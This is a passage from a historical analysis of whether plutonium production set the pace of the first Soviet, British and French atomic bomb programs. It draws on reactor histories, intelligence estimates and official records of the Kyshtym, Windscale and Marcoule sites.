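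But much less uranium reached the reactors than these figures imply. Seized and mined uranium totaled about 445 tons by the end of 1947, more than double what the two reactors needed, yet in January 1949 the managers did not have enough for a second load. Some must have become waste or faulty metal, and some must still have been in the processing plants. If half was lost or delayed in this way, the mines alone could not have filled both reactors until late 1948 or 1949. Kurchatov's estimate of a year is plausible on that assumption, but it is only his guess.

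### Two reactors

A reactor needs very pure uranium, and the Soviet Union did not make its first kilogram of uranium metal until the fall of 1944. Nikolaus Riehl, the Auer company's chief scientist, went to the Soviet Union in June 1945 and helped set up a metal plant at Elektrostal, east of Moscow. He became the only German to receive the country's highest honor, Hero of Socialist Labor. Most of the other prominent German scientists worked on enrichment, including early work on the gas centrifuge. This work did not contribute to the first bomb, because the Soviet Union made no HEU until 1951.

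On 25 December 1946 Kurchatov's team started F-1, the experimental reactor, in Moscow. Beria came to watch and asked, "Is that it?" He wanted to know how he could be sure the reactor was running.

Kurchatov had decided to make the first bomb from plutonium, and Medvedev attributes this to the uranium shortage. Running natural uranium through a reactor lowers its share of uranium-235 only slightly, from 0.71% to 0.69%, so an enrichment plant could reuse the uranium after chemists removed the plutonium.

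The production reactor, A-1, stood near Kyshtym in the Urals. According to the Federation of American Scientists, builders finished it in about 18 months, and a reported 70,000 camp inmates worked on the whole complex. Medvedev gives 20,376 prisoners there at the end of 1947 and 45,000 builders of all kinds in 1948, so the 70,000 may include everyone who passed through. Construction began long before the Soviet Union had enough uranium for the reactor, which held all the uranium available in the country when it started in June 1948. If that is right, any further delay at the mines or the metal plant would have delayed the reactor.

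The A-1 reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948 and reached its full power of 100 megawatts 12 days later, according to Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*. Medvedev dates the first chain reaction to 8 June. The Federation of American Scientists gives 19 June as the start of operation, which probably refers to regular operation. Diakov puts the uranium load at 120 to 130 tons, while Medvedev and Oleynikov put it at 150 tons.

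The reactor soon began to leak. Cooling water flowed through the aluminum tubes that held the fuel, and as the tubes corroded, water escaped into the surrounding graphite. After every leak, operators stopped the reactor for up to ten hours to dry the graphite. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that they shut it down on the 20th to replace all the tubes.

The managers could empty the reactor in two ways. The safe way was to drop all the fuel into the water basin below and send it for reprocessing, but this would have damaged many of the fuel blocks, and there was not enough fresh uranium to replace them. The other way was to pull the blocks out from above, sort them by hand and put the sound ones back. The fuel was so radioactive that no one could do this without heavy exposure, but Beria, Kurchatov and two senior officials chose it. Staff and thousands of prisoners removed about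 39,000 blocks in 39 days, and no one recorded the prisoners' doses. Kurchatov sorted some of the blocks himself and received a dangerous dose.

A-1 restarted on 26 March 1949, 65 days after it shut down on 20 January. Holloway, however, puts the shutdown at a year, and Diakov at about three months.

The repair may have mattered more for later bombs than for the first. Diakov estimates that A-1 made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948, and the American Trinity device used about 6 kilograms. So the fuel probably already contained enough plutonium for a bomb, though no one at the time could calculate this exactly and some would be lost in reprocessing. The safe option might still have yielded a first bomb, but it would have left the Soviet Union with an empty reactor and no uranium to refill it.

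### From the reactor to the test

Workers still had to extract the plutonium from the fuel. They unloaded the first fuel after about 100 days and let it cool for 30 to 40 more, so reprocessing would have begun around November 1948. This first batch was probably small, since Medvedev reports that the whole load was in the reactor in January. Workers made the first plutonium metal on 16 April 1949, about ten months after A-1 started. Plutonium from the first Hanford reactor had reached Los Alamos just over four months after startup, but it had not yet been made into metal. Leaks, a new reprocessing plant and a new metal plant accounted for the extra time in the Urals.

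The test came four and a half months after the first piece of metal was made. That piece was not enough for a bomb, so the wait between having enough material and having a finished device must have been shorter. By the first of the three criteria, the Soviet case fits the claim that material set the pace. It fits better than Trinity does, because the Soviet designers started with a proven design and their laboratory had been at work since the spring of 1946.

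The project had also missed earlier dates. Kurchatov originally promised a bomb in 1947, but Beria had to tell Stalin that this was impossible, and the date slipped further. Holloway attributes the trouble to plutonium production and uranium enrichment.

### What the spies supplied

The Soviet Union received its first important intelligence in October 1941, when a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible within a few years. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Beria suspected a trap. Kurchatov saw the report about a year later and judged that very good physicists had written it. He went through more than 200 intelligence reports in late 1942, but the project stayed small. In May 1945 he and Beria were asking for just 400 more people.

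The most valuable information came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. He reported the flaw in reactor-made plutonium that had ended work there on the plutonium gun. Soviet scientists could not have found the flaw themselves, since they had no plutonium to study. Fuchs also described the implosion bomb. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Holloway thinks they would have built the simpler uranium bomb first if HEU had been available earlier.

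The copying saved less work than one might expect, because Kurchatov could not tell his staff where the information came from, and they often had to work out results he already had. Many believed another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and they admired his intuition.

Intelligence also helped show Soviet planners which kinds of plant were worth building. An August 1945 report by Kurchatov and Kikoin, described in *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008), lists the methods "known abroad" for making uranium-235 and plutonium: graphite reactors, heavy-water reactors, gaseous diffusion and magnetic separation. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004) reviews a history by Kruglov, a veteran of the industry, who discusses what intelligence contributed to its different parts.

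How far the Soviet plants copied American ones is less clear. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* says the first Soviet reactor and the bomb were both almost exact copies of American ones. This is too strong for A-1, at least. Its fuel channels ran vertically, while Hanford's ran horizontally, and it had less than half the power of the first Hanford reactor. Knowing in 1945 that gaseous diffusion worked also did not give the Soviet Union a working diffusion plant in time, and it had no HEU until 1951.

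The timing of the Soviet program is the best evidence of how much espionage helped. Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority on 20 August 1945, and the first Soviet test came 48 months later. The Americans took 31 months from Roosevelt's approval of full-scale plants to Trinity, with no design to copy and no certainty that a bomb would work. Soviet industry was weaker and the war had wrecked the west of the country, so the comparison is imperfect, but the Soviet program took about a year and a half longer despite having the American design. Holloway believes that Soviet physicists would have succeeded without espionage, but more slowly, though no one has given a convincing estimate of the delay. A copied design shortens a program only if the weapon work would otherwise have finished after the plutonium was ready, and then by no more than that gap.

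### The American forecasts

American intelligence also believed that fissile material would determine when the Soviet Union built its first bomb, but it predicted the wrong date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) collects the forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Earliest possible bomb | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
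| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | probably not before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days after the last of these forecasts. British intelligence, which also based its estimate on the shortage of uranium, had forecast January 1951.

The analysts could not observe the Soviet program directly, so they relied on what they thought they could measure, above all uranium ore. They estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and assumed that export controls on equipment were holding the program back. For both reasons, they thought Soviet scientists, however good, would have to wait for material.

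American analysts had evidence that the Soviet uranium supply was larger than they estimated. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that his plant had begun making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union, which used it to produce uranium metal. By January 1947 the order stood at 30 tons a month, enough for about 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year for non-atomic uses. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case, quotes his section's June 1947 report in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. The section calculated that the calcium pointed to two production reactors with a total of 500 megawatts. It dismissed the idea because the Soviet Union had only an estimated 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. Lowenhaupt later called this "hubris", because no one had considered that the ore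 estimate might be wrong.

The estimate of 514 tons was not obviously too low for a first bomb. It corresponds to about 435 tons of uranium, enough to load F-1 once and A-1 more than twice. But the supposed reserves could not have supported years of production. By Diakov's figures, A-1 later used about 340 tons of uranium a year at 180 megawatts, so two reactors with 500 megawatts would have used up the whole supply in about three years. The reserves would have limited how many bombs the Soviet Union could build, but the analysts treated them as limiting when it could build the first.

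The June 1947 report assumed that the Soviet Union had only just reached the stage that the United States reached in December 1942, when it ran its first small reactor. It added the 31 months that the Americans had then needed to test a bomb and arrived at January 1950. The Soviet reactor F-1 had in fact been running since December 1946, and the same method with that starting date gives July 1949, one month before the actual test. The match is partly luck, because delays at the Soviet plants canceled out the advantage of a copied design. Later forecasts, which gave more weight to scarce ore and export controls, were further off, with a likely date of 1953.

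Steury blames deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about. That fits poorly with Medvedev's figure of about 80% for Central Asia's share of the ore mined on Soviet territory in 1950, and with the evidence that Germany was the main early source. Newspapers had been reporting on the mines in Saxony for more than a year before the test. In the summer of 1948 the CIA told the president that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its estimate of how fast the Soviet stockpile could grow but did not change its estimated date for the first bomb.

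## Britain, 1947–1952: the Windscale piles

In January 1947 a small committee of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain already knew what the Soviet Union had learned from spies. One of those scientists, William Penney, took charge of the British weapon team. But the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended cooperation that same month, and British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

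British scientists knew the American plutonium bomb well, but James Chadwick, the head of the wartime British mission, was the only one who had been allowed to visit the American reactors. Lord Portal, the wartime air force chief who ran the British program, later saw Hanford, but he was not a scientist and brought back little of use. Britain is therefore close to a clean test of how long a country takes to build a bomb when it has a design but no production plants.

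The test is slightly imperfect for two reasons. British scientists in Montreal had designed a reactor during the war and begun working out how to reprocess its fuel. Ministers then approved a reactor and a reprocessing plant on 18 December 1945, a year before they decided to make a bomb, so the plants had a head start on the weapon.

### Plutonium and air cooling

Britain could not afford to pursue every method, as the Americans had. Planners estimated that a reactor and reprocessing plant able to make enough plutonium for 15 bombs a year would cost about £20 million, and a gaseous diffusion plant £30–40 million. Scientists back from Los Alamos also estimated that a uranium bomb would need ten times as much material as a plutonium bomb to produce half the explosive force. Britain also built a diffusion plant, at Capenhurst near Chester, but it started later and made no HEU until 1954.

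Choosing a type of reactor took longer. Engineers first assumed they would cool it with water, as at Hanford. That would have taken about 30 million gallons of very pure water a day, and a sudden loss of water could make such a reactor overheat and release radioactive material. The Americans therefore kept theirs at least 50 miles from any town of more than 50,000 people. Under the American rules, Britain could have built only in the north and west of Scotland. *The story of the Windscale Piles* (Hampshire, 2022) also describes the lack of a large enough site as an early problem. The government rejected building in Canada, which would have cost borrowed dollars and left the reactors under Canadian ownership.

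A gas-cooled reactor avoided this danger. Engineers preferred helium, but most of it came from the United States, and the 1946 act kept the Americans from supplying it for a weapons program. Air was the remaining option. Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of building the plants, estimated that dropping water cooling would cut the cost by 40% and shorten construction. Work on water cooling stopped in April 1947.

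Construction began that September, 21 months after ministers approved the project, at Sellafield, a former munitions site on the coast of Cumberland in northwest England. Officials renamed the site Windscale to avoid confusion with Springfields, the uranium fuel factory near Preston. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Windscale* lists the original facilities as two reactors, which the British called piles, with a chimney each, plus a cooling pond, a waste silo and a reprocessing plant.

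Britain had enough uranium for its first bomb. By the end of 1946 it had received about 1,370 tons of ore under an agreement with the United States to split the output of the Belgian Congo's very rich mine, and more went into a stockpile at Springfields. A uranium shortage forced Britain to cancel a reactor in 1949, which reduced the number of bombs it could make later but did not delay the first.

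### Hinton's bad summer

The reprocessing plant worried Hinton more than the piles did. Its design was based on work in Canada by Robert Spence and a team of 12 chemists and engineers, who had until September 1947 to devise an industrial-scale process. Their only plutonium was in four used fuel rods from an American reactor, from which they extracted 20 milligrams. A bomb like the Trinity device needed 300,000 times as much. Spence met the deadline, but Hinton had to design the plant from these results, knowing that radiation would probably prevent anyone from going in to repair it once it was running.

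Margaret Gowing wrote the official history of the project, *Independence and Deterrence*, with Lorna Arnold's help. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Gowing 1974), a set of extracts from it, describes a crisis in the summer of 1949. A pilot plant at Chalk River, Ontario, which was to confirm Spence's process, was a year late, and research results in general were reaching Hinton six to twelve months behind his schedule. He had promised plutonium by the end of March 1952 and now doubted that he could deliver it.

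Hinton wrote that the urgency of the work meant taking risks that were "quite abnormal". Portal replied that "even a million" pounds spent on safety margins would be money well spent. This did not help because Hinton was short of data, which depended on a Canadian reactor that was having trouble. Portal called a meeting in June, and on the morning it met, news arrived that the pilot plant had completed its first run with radioactive fuel. The run suggested that the process would work, though it did not settle everything.

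In 1948 Walter Zinn, an American reactor physicist, visited Britain and explained how graphite changes shape inside a reactor. The engineers then had to alter the layout of the piles' graphite blocks, which workers were already machining. Shortly before the first pile was due to start, the staff also had to reduce the amount of aluminum in it, because aluminum absorbs neutrons. In August and September 1950, workers spent three weeks clipping a million of the cooling fins on the aluminum fuel cans. This account comes from Arnold's *Windscale 1957*, as quoted in Lowry (2017).

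The first pile started in October 1950 and the second in June 1951. They made less plutonium than planned because of errors in the design calculations.

### How large the shortfall was

Nuclear Engineering International gives the two piles' combined design output as 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. Actual production is harder to establish, but *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, which the Ministry of Defence released in 2000, records that Windscale sent the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston 20.3 kilograms in the financial year from April 1952 to March 1953 and 89.9 kilograms in the next. Shipments averaged 82 kilograms a year over the four years from April 1953.

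Some of this was probably old material. Aldermaston returned 31 kilograms of scrap and residues to Windscale over those four years, and Windscale recovered the plutonium and sent it back. Without it, the annual average falls to about 74 kilograms. Nuclear Engineering International rates each pile at 100 megawatts of heat, and at one gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, two piles would make 73 kilograms a year. The agreement may be a coincidence, because other accounts rate each pile at 180 megawatts. The ministry also warns that its records from before the mid-1960s are less reliable, although Windscale's are the best.

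The important figure for the first bomb is the 20.3 kilograms, a fifth of the planned annual output. If it arrived at an even rate, Aldermaston had about 6.8 kilograms by 1 August 1952, the deadline for the test bomb's core, compared with the roughly 6 kilograms used at Trinity. Deliveries more likely started slowly and sped up, which would have left Penney with less than 6.8 kilograms and no margin.

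Windscale also made its first plutonium metal more than 17 months after its first pile started, against about ten months in the Soviet Union. Builders finished the reprocessing plant on schedule in April 1951, ten months before it processed its first radioactive fuel on 25 February 1952, so the plant did not cause the delay. Used fuel normally cooled under water for 150 days, so the first batch must have left the pile by about the end of September 1951, after as much as a year inside. The delay therefore came partly from slow production in the pile and partly from a cooling period much longer than the 30 to 40 days Soviet managers had allowed.

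Windscale made its first piece of plutonium metal on 31 March 1952, the last day of Hinton's deadline, according to Gowing, though Lowry gives 28 March. The piece was about the size of a ten-penny coin and too impure for a bomb. Staff at Windscale and Harwell, the government's atomic research center near Oxford, had to improve the process, and Penney got his first shipment in June. Meeting the August deadline took extraordinary measures. Improvements to the bomb's design also helped, cutting the plutonium it needed by 15%, which saved roughly three weeks at that year's average rate of delivery.

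### The Canadian plutonium

After 1946, the only plutonium British scientists could get for research came from NRX, a reactor at Chalk River that a British-Canadian team had designed during the war under John Cockcroft, later the director of Harwell. Used fuel rods from NRX became available in mid-1948, but Harwell had no laboratory fit to handle more than traces of plutonium until the summer of 1949.

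Chalk River sent plutonium in solution, and Harwell first turned it into metal in December 1951, more than three months before Windscale produced any. Penney's metallurgists had chosen an alloy for the core but could not be sure it was practical until they had plutonium metal to work with, and they went on to use further Canadian supplies.

The Canadian website that reprints Gowing's account heads this passage "Canadian Plutonium Essential to Bomb Test", which is fair as a statement about the timetable. Without the Canadian metal, the metallurgists would have started in April 1952 at the earliest, with impure samples and only six months before the test. Whether any Canadian plutonium went into the bomb is much less clear. The ministry's account shows no deliveries from Harwell to Aldermaston in 1952–53, but it also includes 370 kilograms from unidentified places, mostly in the early years,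 so it does not settle the question.

### Was the weapon ready first?

| Date | Fissile material | Bomb and test site |
|---|---|---|
| December 1945 | Ministers approve a reactor and reprocessing plant | |
| January 1947 | | Ministers decide to build a bomb |
| September 1947 | Construction begins at Windscale | |
| April 1950 | | Penney's team takes over Aldermaston |
| October 1950 | First pile starts | |
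| May–June 1951 | Second pile starts | Australia agrees to host the test |
| December 1951 | First metal, from Canadian plutonium | First large uranium castings, with flaws |
| March 1952 | First Windscale metal, impure | |
| June 1952 | First shipment to Penney | Bomb leaves by ship without its core |
| August 1952 | Enough for a core | Ship reaches Australia |
| October 1952 | | Test |

Penney's team started late and short of people. Penney did not learn until May 1947 that he would lead it. He first asked for 220 staff, but by mid-1948 he needed nearly 500. The search for a new site took six months, partly because the air force refused to give up the first airfield he wanted. Some facilities came early. According to Heritage Calling (2022), a blog by the conservation body Historic England, the laboratory on Foulness Island in Essex where the test device was put together was designed in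 late 1947. Others barely came in time. Aldermaston's plutonium building was not ready until April 1952, and factories delivered the first of the bomb's explosive charges that year. The plant that extracted polonium, a short-lived radioactive element made in the piles and needed for one small part of the bomb, opened in June.

On 5 June 1952 the frigate HMS *Plym* took the bomb aboard, without its core, for an eight-week voyage to the Monte Bello Islands off Western Australia. The rest of the bomb was almost complete by then, but Penney did not have enough plutonium until about 1 August, so the material finished last by only about two months. Making the core and flying it to Australia took up part of the nine weeks between the plutonium deadline and the test on 3 October.

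Britain fits the claim that fissile material sets the pace in that a faster weapon team would not have produced a bomb sooner. But earlier plutonium would not have helped much either. If Windscale had delivered a year earlier, Penney would have had nowhere at Aldermaston to work on the plutonium and no complete set of explosives, and the test might have moved forward by a few months. The weapon work was partly timed to match the plutonium. In 1950 officials fixed the test for October 1952, and Penney's team planned backward from that date, knowing that Windscale's plutonium would not arrive before the spring of 1952. Their timetable is therefore poor evidence of how quickly they could have worked.

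Knowing the design saved Britain less time than one might expect. Penney's team meant to copy the American plutonium bomb as closely as possible, but took more than five years to make one, over twice as long as Los Alamos. The team had less than a tenth of Los Alamos's staff, and much of its work was manufacturing: casting, machining and testing parts that its members had seen but often had not made themselves.

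### Why it took so long

Britain took 69 months to go from deciding to make a bomb to testing one, compared with 48 for the Soviet Union and 31 for the United States. Counting from the approval of the plants in December 1945, it took over 81 months. Britain had good information and plenty of ore, so a lack of either cannot explain the difference. The 21 months before construction began account for a good part of it. Most of the rest was the time needed to build the piles and get plutonium out of them in peacetime, when the country was short of money and skilled workers.

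As in other programs, most of the money went to producing fissile material. Between 1946 and 1953 Hinton's production organization spent £72 million, Harwell almost £27 million, and the weapons establishment a little over £9.5 million, or about 9% of the total. Hinton's spending included £14 million for the Capenhurst diffusion plant, which contributed nothing to the first bomb, but excluding it would raise the weapons establishment's share only to 10%.

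After the Soviet test of August 1949, the United States proposed to make American bombs available to Britain if it gave up building its own. The British refused to depend on another country for such a weapon and suggested instead that the Americans store bombs in Britain under British control, which would have given Britain nuclear weapons well before 1952. The plan failed because several senior Americans opposed it and because, in February 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, then working at Harwell, as a Soviet spy.

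After the test, plutonium was no longer the main constraint on having a usable weapon. The air force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953, thirteen months after the test, but had no aircraft that could carry them until the Valiant bomber arrived in February 1955.

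## France, 1952–1960: the Marcoule reactors

France tested its first atomic bomb, Gerboise Bleue, in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. Parliament had voted to fund plutonium reactors in July 1952, at least two and a half years before any French government decided to build a weapon. Britain had also approved its plants before it approved a bomb, but only a year before, and its planners had sized the plants by the number of bombs they could supply.

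### A plan for plutonium

General Charles de Gaulle's provisional government created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy commission, in October 1945, with a founding ordinance that covered science, industry and national defense. The CEA's first scientific head, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, opposed nuclear weapons, and the government dismissed him in April 1950 over his ties to the Communist Party. The official history of the commission's weapons division, CEA/DAM (2025), treats the five-year plan of 1952 as the first thing that made a weapons program possible.

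France at first had very little uranium because the United States controlled the ore from the Belgian Congo. According to *France's Marcoule Nuclear Site* (Kojima 2019), the CEA secured about 10 tons in 1946, most of which Joliot-Curie had hidden in Morocco during the war. In November 1948 prospectors found a rich vein at La Crouzille, in south-central France. By September 1952 French mines had produced a total of 60 tons, two-thirds of what the first production reactor would need.

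Félix Gaillard, the junior minister in charge of the CEA, pushed for the plan in 1951. He thought the commission would keep its budget only if its research soon led to something industrial. *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb* (Li, 2022) explains that the scientists chose plutonium over enriched uranium because they knew little about enrichment, the government was unlikely to pay for a plant, and France did not have enough uranium to supply one. They did know something about extracting plutonium, because the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt had worked on it in Canada during the war.

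A plan agreed in November 1951 called for a 45-megawatt reactor that would make 15 kilograms of plutonium a year, a second reactor twice as powerful by 1957, and a reprocessing plant able to handle at least 45 kilograms a year. The estimated cost was 42.85 billion francs. On 3 July 1952 the National Assembly approved 37.7 billion, spread over five years. Forty-five kilograms of plutonium a year would be enough for five bombs annually by the IAEA's 8-kilogram benchmark, or seven with as much plutonium as the Trinity device.

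Communist deputies proposed an amendment that would have banned France from making nuclear weapons. Gaillard replied that it would be odd for France to give up the possibility on principle when so many other countries were making weapons of mass destruction, and a large majority rejected the amendment. The vote kept the option open but did not order a bomb. CEA/DAM dates the first political steps toward a bomb to 1954.

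Sources still disagree about how civilian the plan was. Li argues that civilian needs decided the choice of plutonium, which the scientists wanted as fuel for later reactors. The CEA now says the site's original purpose was to make military plutonium, and the physics magazine *Reflets de la physique* (2018) notes that this purpose stayed confidential until 1958. Electricity was a minor aim. The first reactor's generator could supply about 5 megawatts, and the CIA's *The French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1959) treats power as a by-product of all three reactors. The CEA wanted plutonium from the beginning, but its use remained undecided until 1954.

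### G1, G2 and G3

The CEA built its reactors at Marcoule, on the Rhône near Avignon. Reflets de la physique dates the start of construction to 1953, and Académie de l'air et de l'espace (2020) to 1954. Global Energy Monitor's *Marcoule nuclear power plant* gives 1955 as the start of work on the first reactor, G1, which seems too late, since G1 started up on 7 January 1956.

| Plant | Construction began | Started | Power (megawatts of heat) | Plutonium per year |
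|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1953–1955 | January 1956 | 40 planned, about 35 achieved | 10 kg |
| G2 | March 1955 | July 1958 | 150, later 260 | about 40 kg at 150 megawatts |
| G3 | March 1956 | June 1959 | same design as G2 | about 40 kg at 150 megawatts |
| UP1 (reprocessing) | 1955 | January 1958, at production scale about January 1959 | | |

G1 ran below its planned power because fuel elements kept rupturing. By the rule of one gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, a reactor running nonstop at 35 megawatts would make nearly 13 kilograms a year. CEA/DAM's figure of 10 kilograms therefore implies that G1 ran about 80% of the time.

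The figures for G2 and G3 are less settled. CIA analysts expected 150 megawatts from each in 1959, and about 100 kilograms of plutonium a year from the whole site by late 1960. The World Nuclear Association's *G 2 (Marcoule)* rates G2 at 260 megawatts. A 1964 American intelligence study, summarized in NonProArchive's *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (2023), put the site's capacity at about 160 kilograms a year. The operators probably raised the power of both reactors after the first test.

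Nearly all the plutonium in Gerboise Bleue, France's first bomb, must have come from G1, the smallest of the three Marcoule reactors. By April 1959, nine months after starting up, G2 was generating only 9 of its planned 25–30 megawatts of electricity, and G3 did not start until June, so little of their fuel could have been ready for reprocessing in time. G1 was also the only one of the three whose construction was well under way before the government turned to weapons.

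On 14 December 1959, two months before the test, a channel in G2 overheated while operators were raising the power. Several fuel elements melted and contaminated 100 of the reactor's 1,200 channels, according to Energethique. An accident like this at G1 in 1956 or 1957 could have delayed the bomb by a year or more, because France had no other large source of plutonium.

### From a secret meeting to a dated order

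The treaty for a proposed European Defence Community, a joint Western European army, nearly ended the plan because it would have limited each member to 500 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, France would have needed 12 years to make enough for a Trinity-sized bomb. Pierre Guillaumat, the CEA's administrator, fought the limit, and in August 1954 the National Assembly rejected the treaty.

Pierre Mendès France became prime minister in June 1954. In November his government set up a committee on nuclear explosives, which gave him a plan on 24 December. It called for two more reactors making 70–80 kilograms of plutonium a year, a weapon team inside the CEA, and a test center in the Sahara. Two days later he met ministers and senior officials and concluded that France should start programs for nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines, and keep the weapons decision secret. The defense minister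 was supposed to put a formal proposal to the cabinet, but the government fell in February 1955 before adopting one.

The work went ahead anyway. In late December 1954 the CEA had set up a secret office, the Bureau d'études générales, to design and build the bomb. On 20 May 1955 the next government signed an agreement that gave the CEA 20 billion francs from the defense budget for a third reactor, a reprocessing plant and a nuclear-powered vessel. A secret decree of the same day provided 100 billion francs for military uses of atomic energy, more than twice the budget of the five-year plan.

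Guy Mollet, who became prime minister in 1956, at first opposed a French bomb. He changed his mind during the year, and on 30 November, shortly after the Suez crisis, his ministers signed a second agreement. It made the CEA responsible for building a prototype, if the government decided to have one, and for carrying out test explosions. On 11 April 1958 Gaillard, by then prime minister, ordered the CEA and the armed forces to be ready to begin tests in the first quarter of 1960. De Gaulle returned to power in June and confirmed the order on 22 July.

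American analysts placed the decision later than the French records do. The CIA thought it followed the withdrawal from Suez in November 1956. *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program* (Richelson 2006) dates the change to the fall of Mollet's government in 1957. Secrecy explains much of the difference, but so does the fact that French governments made the decision in steps, any of which a later government could have reversed.

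### The weapon team and the test site

The secret office grew from 70 staff at the end of 1955 to about 190 a year later, 600 in 1957 and nearly 1,000 in September 1958, when it became the CEA's weapons division. Its main center was at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, on land that the CEA bought with secret-service money. France had no bomb design from spies or from scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. According to the CIA, American and British help consisted largely of unclassified information and test equipment.

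The armed forces began looking for a test site in late 1956 and chose Reggane, an oasis in the Algerian desert, in July 1957. Construction started that November, and more than 10,000 people worked at the site at its peak. In February 1958 a French delegation visited the American test site in Nevada and arranged to buy measuring instruments there, which Li says saved months of work.

### The slow part: reprocessing

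At 10 kilograms a year, G1 would have made the 6 kilograms used at Trinity in about seven months. Even allowing for a slow start, its fuel probably contained enough plutonium for a bomb by early 1957. But France did not yet have a full-size plant to extract it. Chemists at a pilot plant near Paris had separated only about one gram by January 1955. Workers left the first load of fuel in G1 until December 1957, a month before the full-size plant, UP1, opened.

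Sources date the start of the UP1 plant by different events. CEA/DAM says it entered service in January 1958. Li writes that it produced its first gram of plutonium in July and made its first delivery to the weapon team in November. The CIA estimated that it reached production scale in about January 1959 and that kilogram quantities became available for weapons work only that summer. CIA analysts blamed the delay on chemical separation problems and "dirty plutonium", meaning metal with too many impurities or too much plutonium-240, but they did not know what had gone wrong at the plant.

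France had an estimated 15 to 25 kilograms of plutonium by July 1959. G1's first load of fuel would have held about 19 kilograms after 23 months at 10 kilograms a year, so UP1 had probably processed most of that load by then. G1 had therefore made the plutonium more than two years before it was ready to use.

If France had started its reprocessing plant in 1953, when work at Marcoule may have begun, instead of 1955, the plant might have delivered plutonium in 1957. Engineers would have had to design it without results from the pilot plant, which was finished only in early 1954. Hinton successfully took a similar risk at Windscale. But the French weapon team had fewer than 200 people at the end of 1956 and could not have used the plutonium quickly, so an earlier plant would have made the weapon the pacing item.

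### Plutonium, device or politics?

France tested its device in February 1960, about seven months after the plutonium became available in July 1959. The gap was two weeks or less for Trinity and about two months for Britain. If the rest of the French device had been ready when the plutonium was, the test could have come in the fall of 1959. The CIA thought France would be able to test by November.

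The device was still unfinished in late 1959. The designers were still changing the amount of plutonium it would use, and the powerful computers they had ordered had arrived only that year. The final yield prediction reached Reggane the day before the test. Late plutonium caused some of this, because the metallurgists could not start working with it until the first deliveries in November 1958. Britain had filled the same gap with plutonium from Canada, but France had no such supplier. A bad year at UP1 therefore also delayed the weapon work, so seven months overstates how far that work lagged for reasons of its own.

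The CIA wrote that difficulties in acquiring fissile material had delayed the French test. The delay was relative to American expectations, since analysts had suggested in September 1958 that France might test soon, and to de Gaulle's wish to test as early as possible. France still met its own deadline, since Gaillard had asked for readiness in the first quarter of 1960 and the test took place in the middle of that quarter, 22 months after his request.

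Although this makes the date look political, Gaillard could not choose it freely, because UP1 had not yet produced any plutonium when he gave the order. His advisers presumably estimated when the plutonium and the device would be ready and added some margin, most of which UP1's problems then used up. Politics did little to slow the work after that. De Gaulle was in a hurry, and the CIA expected France to test even if the existing nuclear powers agreed to a test ban.

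The exact day depended on the weather. The test team waited for a forecast of strong, steady winds that would carry the fallout away from inhabited areas, and fired at sunrise on 13 February. The bomb released energy equal to about 60,000 tons of TNT, three times what the CIA had predicted.

Most likely, France had too little plutonium for a test before the fall of 1959, and the weapon team then spent the remaining months finishing the device for a date already set. A faster team could have brought the test forward by a few months at most. An earlier reprocessing plant could have brought it forward further, provided the government had also hired the team earlier.

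### Four possible starting dates

How long France took depends on which decision counts as the start. This problem affects every estimate of time to a bomb, but it is unusually large for France. The table counts the months from each decision to July 1959, when the CIA thought France had enough plutonium, and to the test.

| Start | What France had at that point | Months to enough plutonium | Months to test |
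|---|---|---|---|
| July 1952, vote on the five-year plan | Uranium mines and one small research reactor | 84 | 91 |
| December 1954, Mendès France's meeting | G1 under construction, no weapon team | 54 | 61 |
| November 1956, second agreement | G1 running, UP1 under construction, about 190 weapon staff | 31 | 38 |
| April 1958, Gaillard's order | UP1 open but not yet producing, more than 600 weapon staff | 15 | 22 |

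Measured from 1952, much of the delay was political, because the plan ran on a modest civilian budget for nearly three years before military money arrived. If the count starts in December 1954, reprocessing was the main cause, since work on UP1 had not begun and G1 was only a year from starting up. The main cause is less clear from November 1956, when the plant and the weapon team both still had most of their work ahead of them. Wohlstetter's team allowed four years for a country with a reactor but no reprocessing plant, which was roughly France's position at that point. France took a little over three years, with its plant already half built at the start.

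By April 1958, G1 had already been making plutonium for 27 months. Counting from that date includes only the last stage of the work and makes it look as though France built a bomb in under two years.

December 1954 is the best French date to compare with the British decision of January 1947, since each government had already approved its plants when it decided to build a bomb. France took 61 months from that decision to its first test and Britain took 69, although Britain had scientists from Los Alamos and France did not. But France had approved its plants 30 months before the decision, and Britain only 13 months before. Counting from the approval of the plants, France took longer, at 91 months against about 82 for Britain.

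## China, 1958–1964: the Lanzhou enrichment plant

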